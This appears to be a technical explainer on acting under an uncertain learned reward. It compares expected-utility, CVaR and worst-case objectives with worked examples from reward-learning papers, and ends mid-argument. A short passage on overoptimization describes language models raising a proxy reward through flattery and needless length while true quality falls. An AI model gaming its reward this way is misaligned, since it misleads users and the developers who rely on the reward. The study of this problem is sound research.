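# Acting on an uncertain learned utility: expected-value, risk-averse and worst-case objectives

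## Learned utilities, reward posteriors and measures of risk

Reward learning methods give an artificial agent a goal that nobody has written down. Designers collect evidence of what people want, usually comparisons between two outcomes or demonstrations of a task, and fit a function that scores each outcome. Decision theorists call this function a utility function and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function; the terms mean the same thing here. The agent then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting language models to people's preferences, works this way.

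Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, note that infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same set of demonstrations. They give the examples of a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road and a vacuuming robot that comes to a new floor pattern. Both must act even though the demonstrations don't show them what to do. A designer can represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions, but must then decide whether the agent should maximise its average score across the distribution, its score under the worst plausible function, or something in between. This choice can change the agent's policy even when the distribution stays the same.

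### From comparisons to a distribution over rewards

Most reward models for language rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking items by paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each option a score r and ties the scores to choices by the formula

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the scores are equal, each option is chosen half the time. Option a is chosen about 73% of the time if its score is 1 higher, and about 95% if it is 3 higher. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined. To fit a reward model, a developer adjusts its parameters to maximise the probability of the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

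*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) restates the classical result that, with enough comparisons, the fitted probabilities converge on the true ones. This holds only if people choose as the model assumes, and no preference dataset comes close to covering everything a language model might write. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, attributes that uncertainty to this gap between a finite sample and the whole domain of natural language.

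Bayes' rule represents uncertainty about the reward function as a distribution, the reward posterior. It multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability that function gives to the observed choices, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the simplest case, raters compare a single pair of responses, and every probability of choosing response a is equally plausible at the start. If raters choose a in three comparisons out of four, the posterior for that probability has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If they choose it in 300 out of 400, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Hong and colleagues' reward model similarly has two outputs for each response, one for its utility and one for the amount of evidence behind it.

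For a large neural network nobody can compute the posterior exactly, and researchers use several substitutes:

- **Samples.** Brown and colleagues draw N reward functions by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each function in proportion to its posterior probability, and give each draw a weight of 1/N.
- **A Gaussian process.** This is a distribution over functions under which the scores of any finite set of responses are jointly normal, so that every response has a mean, a variance and a covariance with every other.
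- **A normal approximation for part of one network.** The developer fits one model and places a normal distribution around some of its parameters, often only those of the last layer.
- **An ensemble.** The developer trains several reward models from different random starting points, sometimes on resampled data, and reads their disagreement as uncertainty.

Ensembles are the most common way to measure uncertainty in a learned reward, but small ones measure it poorly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%.

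### Ignorance, noise and disagreement

The reward posterior expresses epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. This uncertainty is distinct from the noise in raters' choices. A rater who sees the same pair twice may choose differently, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this by predicting the probability of each choice. If two responses are equally good, four thousand comparisons between them will split about evenly, and the posterior will concentrate tightly around a reward difference of zero. Little uncertainty about that difference will remain, but the next rater's choice will be no easier to predict.

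Disagreement among people can produce the same even split. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, a single reward function will score both kinds of answer equally, with high confidence, although no rater is indifferent between them. More comparisons of the same sort will not help, since no single function describes both groups. The usual training data also do not record how strong each preference was. Hahami and colleagues point out that a preference held with probability 0.51 receives the same label as one held with probability 0.99.

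The word "variance" can therefore mislead. Some of the reward models that *RewardUQ* surveys output a mean and a variance for each response, with the variance meant to capture noise in the ratings. An objective that penalised this variance would penalise a response because raters disagreed about it, even if thousands of ratings had established its average score precisely.

### Why return is linear in the reward

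An agent that acts over many steps collects a reward at each one, and its return is the expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. Brown and colleagues write the return as the product of two lists. One holds the expected discounted number of times that the policy π takes each action a in each state s, written u_π(s, a). The other holds the reward for doing so. Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives

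return(π, r) = Σ u_π(s, a) · r(s, a).

Suppose the vacuuming robot's policy makes eight discounted visits to ordinary carpet, which earns 1 per visit, and two to a rug with an unfamiliar pattern. The rug is equally likely to earn 0.5 per visit or, because the robot damages it, −3. The return is 9 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the average return is 5.5. Using the rug's posterior mean reward of −1.25 gives the same result, 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, because for any fixed policy the average of the returns equals the return under the average reward function.

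Return is linear in the visit frequencies as well. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its return under each reward function is the average of the two policies' returns. The frequencies account for chance, whether it comes from the agent's coin or from a slipping wheel, so any spread in return across the posterior comes only from uncertainty about the reward. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the frequencies are the probabilities of its possible responses.

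### Three responses and four reward functions

Let an agent have three possible responses, and let its posterior consist of four equally likely reward functions.

| Response | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 75 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Response A scores far higher than the others under three of the functions and does great harm under the fourth. B and C have the same mean, but of the two, only B's score depends on which function is right. A policy may also randomise among the three responses. If it gives A and B half the time each, its expected returns under the four functions are 6, 6, 6 and −2, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12. This variance is much lower than 39, the average of the separate variances of A and B, because B does best under the one function where A does badly.

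### Lower quantiles, CVaR and coherence

Banks and investors have long had to summarise a spread of possible results in one cautious number, and the standard measures of risk come from finance. The lower quantile, or value at risk (VaR), is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability alpha:

VaR_α[X] = the largest x for which P(X ≥ x) ≥ α.

At alpha = 0.75, the lower quantiles of A, B and C are 10, 2 and 3. A's quantile would still be 10 even if its score under the fourth function were minus one million. Raising alpha to 0.8 lowers A's quantile to −10.

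Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst (1 − alpha) share of the posterior. At alpha = 0.75 the worst quarter is a single function for each response, and the CVaRs are −10, 2 and 3. At alpha = 0.5 they are 0, 2 and 3, and at alpha = 0 they are the ordinary means. Sometimes the worst share includes only part of a function's weight. The worst 40% for A includes all of r4, which has a weight of 0.25, and 0.15 from functions that score 10, so the CVaR at alpha = 0.6 is (−2.5 + 1.5) / 0.4 = −2.5. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) works through cases of this kind. Its figures, like most in finance, are losses, so high values are bad and the signs are reversed.

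CVaR owes much of its popularity to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who showed how to optimise it without first finding the quantile. For returns, their formula becomes

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) },

and with a finite list of sampled reward functions it turns the search for a policy into a linear program. The more familiar definition, the average of all results at or below the quantile, is safe only for continuous distributions. Applied to response A at alpha = 0.75, it finds a quantile of 10, notices that every score is at or below 10, and gives 5, when the worst quarter of the posterior holds nothing but −10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), warn that a careless definition can forfeit the measure's best mathematical property when the distribution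 has jumps. Posteriors made of samples or ensemble members always have them. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, establishes that CVaR keeps the property for such distributions.

The property is coherence. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four requirements for a sensible measure of risk. For a measure that scores returns, so that higher is better, they come to this:

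1. A policy that does at least as well as another under every reward function gets at least as high a score.
2. Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
3. Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
4. The score of two sets of returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

The last two requirements together imply that a mixture of two policies never scores below the weighted average of their scores. CVaR meets all four requirements, but the lower quantile fails the fourth. A response D that scores −10, 10, 10 and 10 shows the failure. At alpha = 0.75, both A and D have a lower quantile of 10. An even mixture of them returns 0, 10, 10 and 0. The mixture never returns −10, yet its lower quantile is 0, which is worse than that of either response alone. Its CVaR, by contrast, rises from −10 to 0.

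Another natural measure, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, fails the first requirement, as Sarykalin and colleagues note for the corresponding measure of losses. B never scores below 2, but its mean minus one standard deviation is about 1.3, less than the 2 that a response scoring 2 under every function would get.

Brown and colleagues prefer CVaR to the quantile because CVaR is coherent and reflects how bad the tail is, and because optimising a policy for the quantile is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently). But Sarykalin and colleagues note that estimates of the quantile are more stable, and that CVaR can do worse on new data when the tail is modelled poorly. This is a real concern for learned rewards. With five reward models and alpha = 0.8, the worst fifth of the posterior is one model, so the CVaR of a response is that model's output.

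### Optimising a language model against a learned reward

Developers seldom let a language model maximise a learned reward without restraint. They start from a reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage of training, and subtract a charge for moving away from it:

expected reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two distributions differ. Here it is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its reference probability. Hahami and colleagues give the solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores higher than another by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. A large β thus keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling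 requires no further training of the model. The developer draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

Either method can lead to overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the learned reward while the true quality of the responses falls. Hahami and colleagues list flattery of the user and needless length among the symptoms. Having people judge true quality is expensive, so many experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of human preferences. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller "proxy" model learns from those labels, and the policy optimizes the proxy while the experimenters track both scores. Gao and colleagues established in 2023 that the two scores diverge as training goes on. This setup makes overoptimization inexpensive to measure, but the gold model is itself a learned reward, and any errors it shares with the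 proxy will not appear as a gap between their scores.

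## The case for maximising expected utility

The simplest way to act on a reward posterior is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, weighting each reward function by its probability. An agent that does this is risk-neutral about its own goal, because its choice depends only on the average of the plausible reward functions, however much they differ. Brown and colleagues object that such policies can be overly optimistic and that their performance varies too much for medicine or driving. Defenders answer that a properly constructed utility function already accounts for risk, so an agent that adds a further penalty for uncertainty is making a mistake.

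### Why only the mean reward matters

The vacuuming robot's average return was the same as its return under the posterior mean reward, r̄. In general, if p(r) is the posterior probability of reward function r,

Σ_r p(r) · return(π, r) = Σ_{s,a} u_π(s, a) · [ Σ_r p(r) · r(s, a) ] = return(π, r̄),

because the visit frequencies u_π(s, a) do not depend on which reward function is right. Since this holds for every policy, the policy with the highest expected return is the best policy for r̄. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same choice, even if one of them includes a catastrophe and the other no uncertainty at all. With the three responses and four reward functions of the earlier example, the means are 5, 3 and 3, so the agent gives response A. It would do the same if A were certain to score 5.

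Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result for agents that infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They minimised the expected loss, where the loss is the return of the best policy for the true reward function minus the return of the chosen policy. The best return under each function does not depend on the agent's choice, so minimising the expected loss also maximises the expected return. Response A loses nothing under the first three functions and 16 under the fourth, where B would have scored 6, so A's expected loss is 4, compared with 6 for both B and C. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument for Bayesian regret, which is this loss averaged over the posterior.

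Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every p-norm, a family of formulas for combining the losses from different starting states into one number, but their proof supports it only for a single starting state or a plain sum of losses. Other norms are not linear in the return. If the developer squares the losses, adds them and takes the root, the policy given by the theorem may not have the lowest expected loss.

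The result saves a risk-neutral agent a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions from the posterior, average them and solve one ordinary planning problem. The agent may not need to compute a posterior at all, because the posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, and a model can be trained to minimise that error directly. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, this method does as well on average as any other use of the same evidence, provided that people behave in deployment as they did in the training data.

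### Adding a KL penalty

The result survives the usual charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. The charge does not depend on the reward, so averaging over the posterior changes only the first term of the objective, which becomes

E_π[r̄(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from π. The solution already given for a single reward function suggests trying the same formula with r̄:

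π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y) / β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r̄(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. With this in place of r̄(y), the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With β = 1, the best policy gives A 79% of the time, and with β = 2 it gives A 58% of the time. Both policies split the rest equally between B and C, although B's score is uncertain and C's is not. The developer must average the rewards before taking the exponential, since averaging exp(reward / β) instead produces an "optimistic" effective reward that favours uncertain responses. In best-of-n sampling, maximising expected utility means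 returning the response with the highest posterior mean, though the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

### Whether a utility function already accounts for risk

The defence of choosing A, even though one of four equally likely functions gives it −10, is that utilities already reflect attitudes to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measured utility by choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Someone who disliked risk more would demand a better chance of Cardiff before giving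 up Bangkok, so Bangkok would have a higher utility for them.

The same reasoning applies to responses A and C. On a scale from −10 to 10, a score of 3 lies 65% of the way up, so if the scores are utilities in this sense, a certain 3 is exactly as good as a 65% chance of 10 and a 35% chance of −10. Response A is better than that gamble because it offers a 75% chance of 10. An agent that chose C because A is risky would contradict the preferences that gave C its score, and would count the risk twice. A designer who thinks the harm under r4 is worse than −10 should lower that score. If the score is below −18, A's mean falls below 3 and the agent stops choosing it, with no separate penalty for uncertainty.

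Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a scale exists if and only if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity.** If Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- **Continuity.** If Y lies between X and Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
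- **Independence.** If Y is at least as good as X, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third option.

Their theorem assumes known probabilities, which nobody has for reward functions, so Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem fits better. He derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, each of which produces some outcome in every possible state of the world. His counterpart to independence, the sure-thing principle, requires people choosing between two acts to ignore the states in which both have the same outcome. To apply the theorem to learned rewards, a designer treats which reward function is right as part of the state. Uncertainty about what a person wants is then handled in the same way as uncertainty about the weather. Theorists who use ambiguity-averse axioms reject this step.

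The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out two arguments for obeying the axioms. One is that violating them can leave people worse off by their own standards. If someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a trader can charge them for a series of swaps that leaves them with the item they started with and less money. Someone who foresees the later swaps can avoid the simplest version of this "money pump", but they can still lose money to other sequences of offers. Almost every violation of the axioms exposes people to losses of this kind, even if they plan ahead.

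The other argument is that maximising expected utility is very likely to produce the highest total over many independent decisions, provided that the probabilities and utilities are not too extreme. This gives little support to risk neutrality about a learned reward, because the decisions share any error in that reward and so are not independent. In a thousand separate gambles, each with a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of −10, the average would almost certainly be close to 5. But if an agent gives response A a thousand times under one unknown reward function, the average is 10 with probability 75% and −10 with probability 25%. The money-pump argument avoids this problem because it does not rely on repetition.

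Many people's choices violate independence. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, leaving a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, many of the same people prefer the gamble. No utility function for money fits both choices. If these preferences are reasonable, the utility scale does not capture the whole attitude to risk, and adding some further caution need not count the same risk aversion twice. One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, since winning nothing is more frustrating for someone who has just given up a certain $2,400. The textbook itself treats a desire for predictability as coherent.

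A more practical difficulty with learned rewards is that raters compare responses, not lotteries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 4.6 means that raters choose the better response 99% of the time. Raters might prefer a text without a spelling mistake as consistently as they prefer one without dangerous advice, and the model would then assign both improvements the same value. The charge of double counting therefore holds only for scores that reflect the risks people would accept. Under expected utility theory, other scores can be converted into utilities before averaging. If the conversion stretches the low end of the scale, it will lower the average of a response like A, whose score might be very bad.

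### When the agent can ask first

The derivation assumed that visit frequencies do not depend on which reward function is right. That assumption fails when the agent can gather evidence before it acts, because its behaviour then depends on the evidence, which depends on the reward function. The agent should still maximise expected return, but it can no longer do so by planning for r̄ alone.

An agent that knew the right function would give A under r1, r2 and r3 and B under r4, for an expected return of (10 + 10 + 10 + 6) / 4 = 9. Without that knowledge it can expect 5, so full knowledge is worth 4, which is also A's expected loss. In general the value of full knowledge is

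E_r[ max over π of return(π, r) ] − max over π of return(π, r̄).

If A, B and C were certain to score 5, 3 and 3, the mean reward would be the same and this value would be zero. The spread of the posterior therefore doesn't affect which response to give now, but it determines whether to ask a question first. Only disagreements that could change the choice matter, so finding out whether r1 or r2 is right is worth nothing, while finding out whether r4 is right is worth the full 4.

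Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the agent can ask someone who answers correctly 80% of the time whether r4 is right. This person will say yes 35% of the time. A yes raises the probability of r4 to 57% and makes B the best choice, with a mean return of 4.3. A no lowers the probability of r4 to 8% and raises A's mean return to 8.5. The expected return from asking first is 7, so the agent should ask if doing so reduces the return by less than 2.

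*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that a good decision seldom requires full knowledge of someone's preferences, and that an agent can ignore information that isn't worth the effort of obtaining. (A POMDP models decisions that depend on facts the agent cannot observe directly.) In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) have the agent keep asking questions until the expected loss of its recommendation falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 2, the agent in the example would act after hearing "no", when its expected loss is 1.2, but would ask again after hearing "yes", when it is 3.4.

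### The most probable reward function

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that Bayesian methods often optimise the most probable reward function, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, rather than the mean of the reward posterior. Training a single reward model in the usual way also produces one best-fitting function rather than an average over the plausible ones.

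Maximising expected utility and following the most probable utility function can recommend different actions. Suppose the four functions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.35. The most probable is r1, which favours A, but r4 is now likely enough to bring A's mean down to 3, below B's mean of 3.4. An agent that follows r1 ignores a 35% chance of serious harm that even a risk-neutral agent would avoid.

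*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) nevertheless defends using the most probable reward function. Choi and Kim argue that the posterior mean includes infinitely many reward functions under which the expert's behaviour would be a mistake, so optimising the mean can lead to actions the expert would never take. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert takes the first action everywhere. The best policy for the posterior mean takes the second action at the left end, whereas the best policy for the most probable function matches the expert's. Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in gridworlds, using the same likelihood for both. With the correct prior, the most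 probable function led to a smaller loss at all four problem sizes for which they report both estimates, and with a uniform prior at three of the four.

These results are compatible with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which guarantees the lowest loss on average over the posterior, not for every true reward function. The theorem also assumes a correct posterior. Choi and Kim's likelihood allowed for an expert who sometimes errs, but their expert never did, so the posterior gave too much weight to functions that the demonstrations should have ruled out. In the gridworlds, the mean also came from a limited number of random samples. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the most probable function is less representative of the posterior when it has several separate peaks.

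A developer may also try to save effort by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model. This gives the mean reward if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in Brown and colleagues' experiments, but usually not if the reward model is a neural network. Suppose a network scores a response by multiplying a feature x by two weights, which are equally likely to be 2 and 2 or −2 and −2. Both versions give a score of 4x, so the reward is certain. But the average of each weight is 0, so the averaged model gives every response a score of zero.

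### Reward functions on different scales

Averaging makes sense only if the reward functions share a unit. A utility function that fits someone's choices between lotteries fits them just as well after multiplication by any positive number, so the choices alone do not fix the unit. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on "expected expected utility", the average over a distribution of utility functions, are sensitive to the way each function is written. In the example, multiplying r4 by a constant has no effect on what r4 recommends, but it can change the agent's choice:

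| r4 multiplied by | Mean of A | Mean of B | Mean of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.25 | 1.65 | 2.33 | A |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | A |
| 10 | −17.5 | 16.5 | 9.75 | B |

Any factor above 1.5 switches the choice from A to B. Adding a constant to one function doesn't change the choice, because it shifts the mean of every response equally. Multiplying all the functions by the same factor doesn't change it either. The argument about double counting also requires a common unit, because it puts a 10 under r1 and a −10 under r4 on the same scale.

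Reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula do have a common unit, since larger score differences predict more consistent choices. But the data determine that unit only loosely when raters nearly always agree. If all ten raters prefer one response to another, a model with a score difference of 4.6 gives that result a probability of 90%, and one with a difference of 6.9 gives it 99%. The evidence barely distinguishes the two models, yet the second has a score difference 1.5 times as large and so has proportionally more influence on the average.

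A developer can rescale each function so that its best response scores 1 and its worst scores 0. A then has a mean of 0.75, against 0.25 for B and 0.30 for C. But rescaling discards the fact that more was at stake under r4, where the best and worst responses were 16 points apart instead of 8. The developer can instead pick two reference outcomes and give them the same two scores under every function, which fixes both the unit and the zero point. This assumes that the difference between those outcomes matters equally whichever function is right, which preferences between lotteries cannot confirm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same obstacle to comparing utilities between people. Two people can rank every lottery identically even though the options range from torment to a dream come true for one of them and only from bad to quite bad for the other.

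## The case for guarding against the worst plausible utility

Maximising expected utility requires a probability for every plausible reward function. A designer may not trust any such probabilities and may know only which reward functions the evidence leaves open. The worst-case (maximin) objective needs only that set, R. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

min over r in R of return(π, r).

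Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, seek a policy that earns a high reward under every reward function consistent with what the agent knows. They cite as an advantage that their method assumes no distribution over rewards. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, argue that the agent should plan for the worst case because the true reward function is unknown. If the true function is in the set the agent considers, this approach guarantees that its return will not fall below the minimum it computed.

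In the example with three responses, the lowest scores of A, B and C are −10, 2 and 3, so an agent guarding against the worst case picks C if it must choose a single response. It can guarantee a higher expected score by randomising. If it gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected score is 2 + 8p under r1, r2 and r3, and 6 − 16p under r4. These are equal at p = 1/6, where the expected score is 10/3 under every function, compared with C's lowest score of 3.

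No policy can guarantee more than 10/3. Suppose r4 had a probability of 1/3. A and B would then both have a mean of 10/3 and C a mean of 3, so no mixture would average more than 10/3, and a policy's worst return is never above its average. Securing this guarantee means giving up some average return, since A's mean under the actual posterior is 5. The guarantee also covers only the expected return, because the agent still gives A one time in six, and that response scores −10 if r4 is right. A designer who cannot accept that risk has to rule out randomising and settle for C.

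### Learning from an expert as a game

Syed and Schapire applied this idea to an apprentice that watches an expert. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as a car's speed and its avoidance of collisions. The weights are unknown, but none is negative and they sum to 1, so more of any feature is never worse. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The apprentice therefore maximises

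min over i of [ V_i(π) − V_i(expert) ],

where V_i is the return when all the weight is on feature i. It can check the features one at a time because a weighted average of the gaps is never below the smallest gap. Copying the expert makes every gap zero, so the best achievable value, v*, is never negative. The apprentice's true return is at least the expert's plus v*.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did badly relative to the expert, and repeats. The final policy randomly picks one of the policies found in these rounds. In a driving simulation, one expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. An earlier algorithm, which matches the expert's features, reproduced both figures. Their apprentice drove at medium speed, hit no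 cars and stayed on the road. It did the same with no expert to watch, when it maximised its own worst-case return. The improvement came from the features, which already encoded that collisions are bad.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, found a faster method, LPAL. It searches directly over the discounted visit frequencies u(s, a) and solves one linear program, which maximises a number B subject to

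1. B ≤ Σ u(s, a) · R_i(s, a) − V_i(expert), for every basic reward function R_i;
2. Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ u(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′), for every state s;
3. u(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first condition makes B a lower bound on every gap. The second requires the visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there, p₀(s), plus the discounted arrivals from other states, where γ is the discount factor. Dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of taking action a there. For a single prompt, the second condition reduces to requiring that the probabilities of the responses sum to 1. In that case, with the expert's values set to zero, the program returns response A with probability 1/6 and response B with probability 5/6. On a grid of 48 by 48 squares with 2,304 basic reward functions, LPAL took 11 seconds, compared with about 19 minutes for the fastest version of the earlier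 algorithm.

LPAL's policies were worse, however, when the expert was far from optimal. Syed and colleagues used three driving experts, each of them the best possible on one basic reward function and mediocre on the other two. They then averaged each policy's return over 10,000 random choices of the true weights:

| Expert is best at | Expert's return | LPAL | Earlier algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
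| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms have the same worst-case guarantee, and the difference comes from ties. No policy can beat an expert on the function for which the expert is optimal, so v* is zero, and every policy that at least matches the expert on all three functions is a maximin solution. Maximin ranks the best of these policies no higher than the worst. It would also rank a response that scored 10, 10, 10 and 3 no higher than C.

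Huang and colleagues use the expert's behaviour only to decide which reward functions are plausible, not as a benchmark for the agent. A function is plausible if the expert's return under it is within ε of the best possible. Suppose an expert takes a route worth 100 under one function and 70 under another, and a second route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both functions are plausible. Syed and Schapire's apprentice would follow the expert, because the second route does worse than the expert's under the first function. The maximin agent would take the second route, whose worst-case return is 90 instead of 70.

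In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, the expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a larger one with five. The maximin agent avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. The comparison agent was weak because they gave it a random reward for the unfamiliar terrain. In a second, more informative experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an unfamiliar block on either side of the track. After learning from an expert who had met only the left block and kept away from it, the agent avoided both. When it also learned from an expert who had passed the right block, it began to pass that block. The new evidence had ruled out the reward functions under which the right block was harmful, so the agent became less cautious without any change to its objective.

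### Terrain the designer never considered

A reward function written by hand also leaves some uncertainty about what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her function assigns lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight into the lava.

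Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward r̃ as evidence about the intended reward r. They assume that the designer is likely to write r̃ to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp( η · return(π_r̃, r) ),

where π_r̃ is the behaviour that r̃ produces in that environment, and η expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Since the training maps contain no lava, a function that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well. Both remain plausible. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them.

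The researchers trained on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, tested on maps with 5% lava, and counted the runs in which the robot entered the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. In another test, it had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements of each square, and the designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain. It did nearly as well there. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The results may overstate how well the approach works, because the researchers had picked their planning method in a preliminary comparison on the same kinds of problem and the test maps resembled the training maps.

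Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the minimum once for the whole route with taking it separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar rugs. One sampled function scores them −3 and 3, and the other scores them 3 and −3. The whole route scores 0 under either function, but the step-by-step minimum is −6, a total that neither function gives. Huang and colleagues say this kind of planning may be too pessimistic, but it worked better in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this was because they had few samples, since a whole-route minimum needs one sample that scores every dangerous terrain badly, while the step-by-step minimum can use a different sample for each.

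They also found that a worst-case agent needs a reference point. The additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent, but it can change the maximin choice. Adding 20 to every score under r4 leaves all of r4's preferences intact and raises A's score there from −10 to 10. A's lowest score is then 10, and the maximin agent always gives A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the reward of the average features seen in training to zero under every function. (Measuring each policy against the best one for the same function is another solution, and leads to minimax regret.)

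### When the best-fitting reward misleads

Pessimism also has a statistical defence that doesn't assume any dislike of risk. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) consider an agent that learns from n comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward of a response is a weighted sum of d known features, θ · φ. The obvious method is to find the weights θ̂ that best fit the comparisons (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and choose the response with the highest fitted reward. They prove that this greedy policy can fail no matter how many comparisons the agent has.

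Their proof uses four responses, here called W, X, Y and Z:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Raters compare X with Y once and W with X in the other n − 1 comparisons. About 27% of the time, the rater comparing X with Y prefers X, even though Y has the higher true reward. The fitted weight on the first feature is then positive, and the greedy agent typically chooses W or X, both at least 1 worse than Z. More comparisons of W with X cannot correct the mistake, because both have the first feature. The expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

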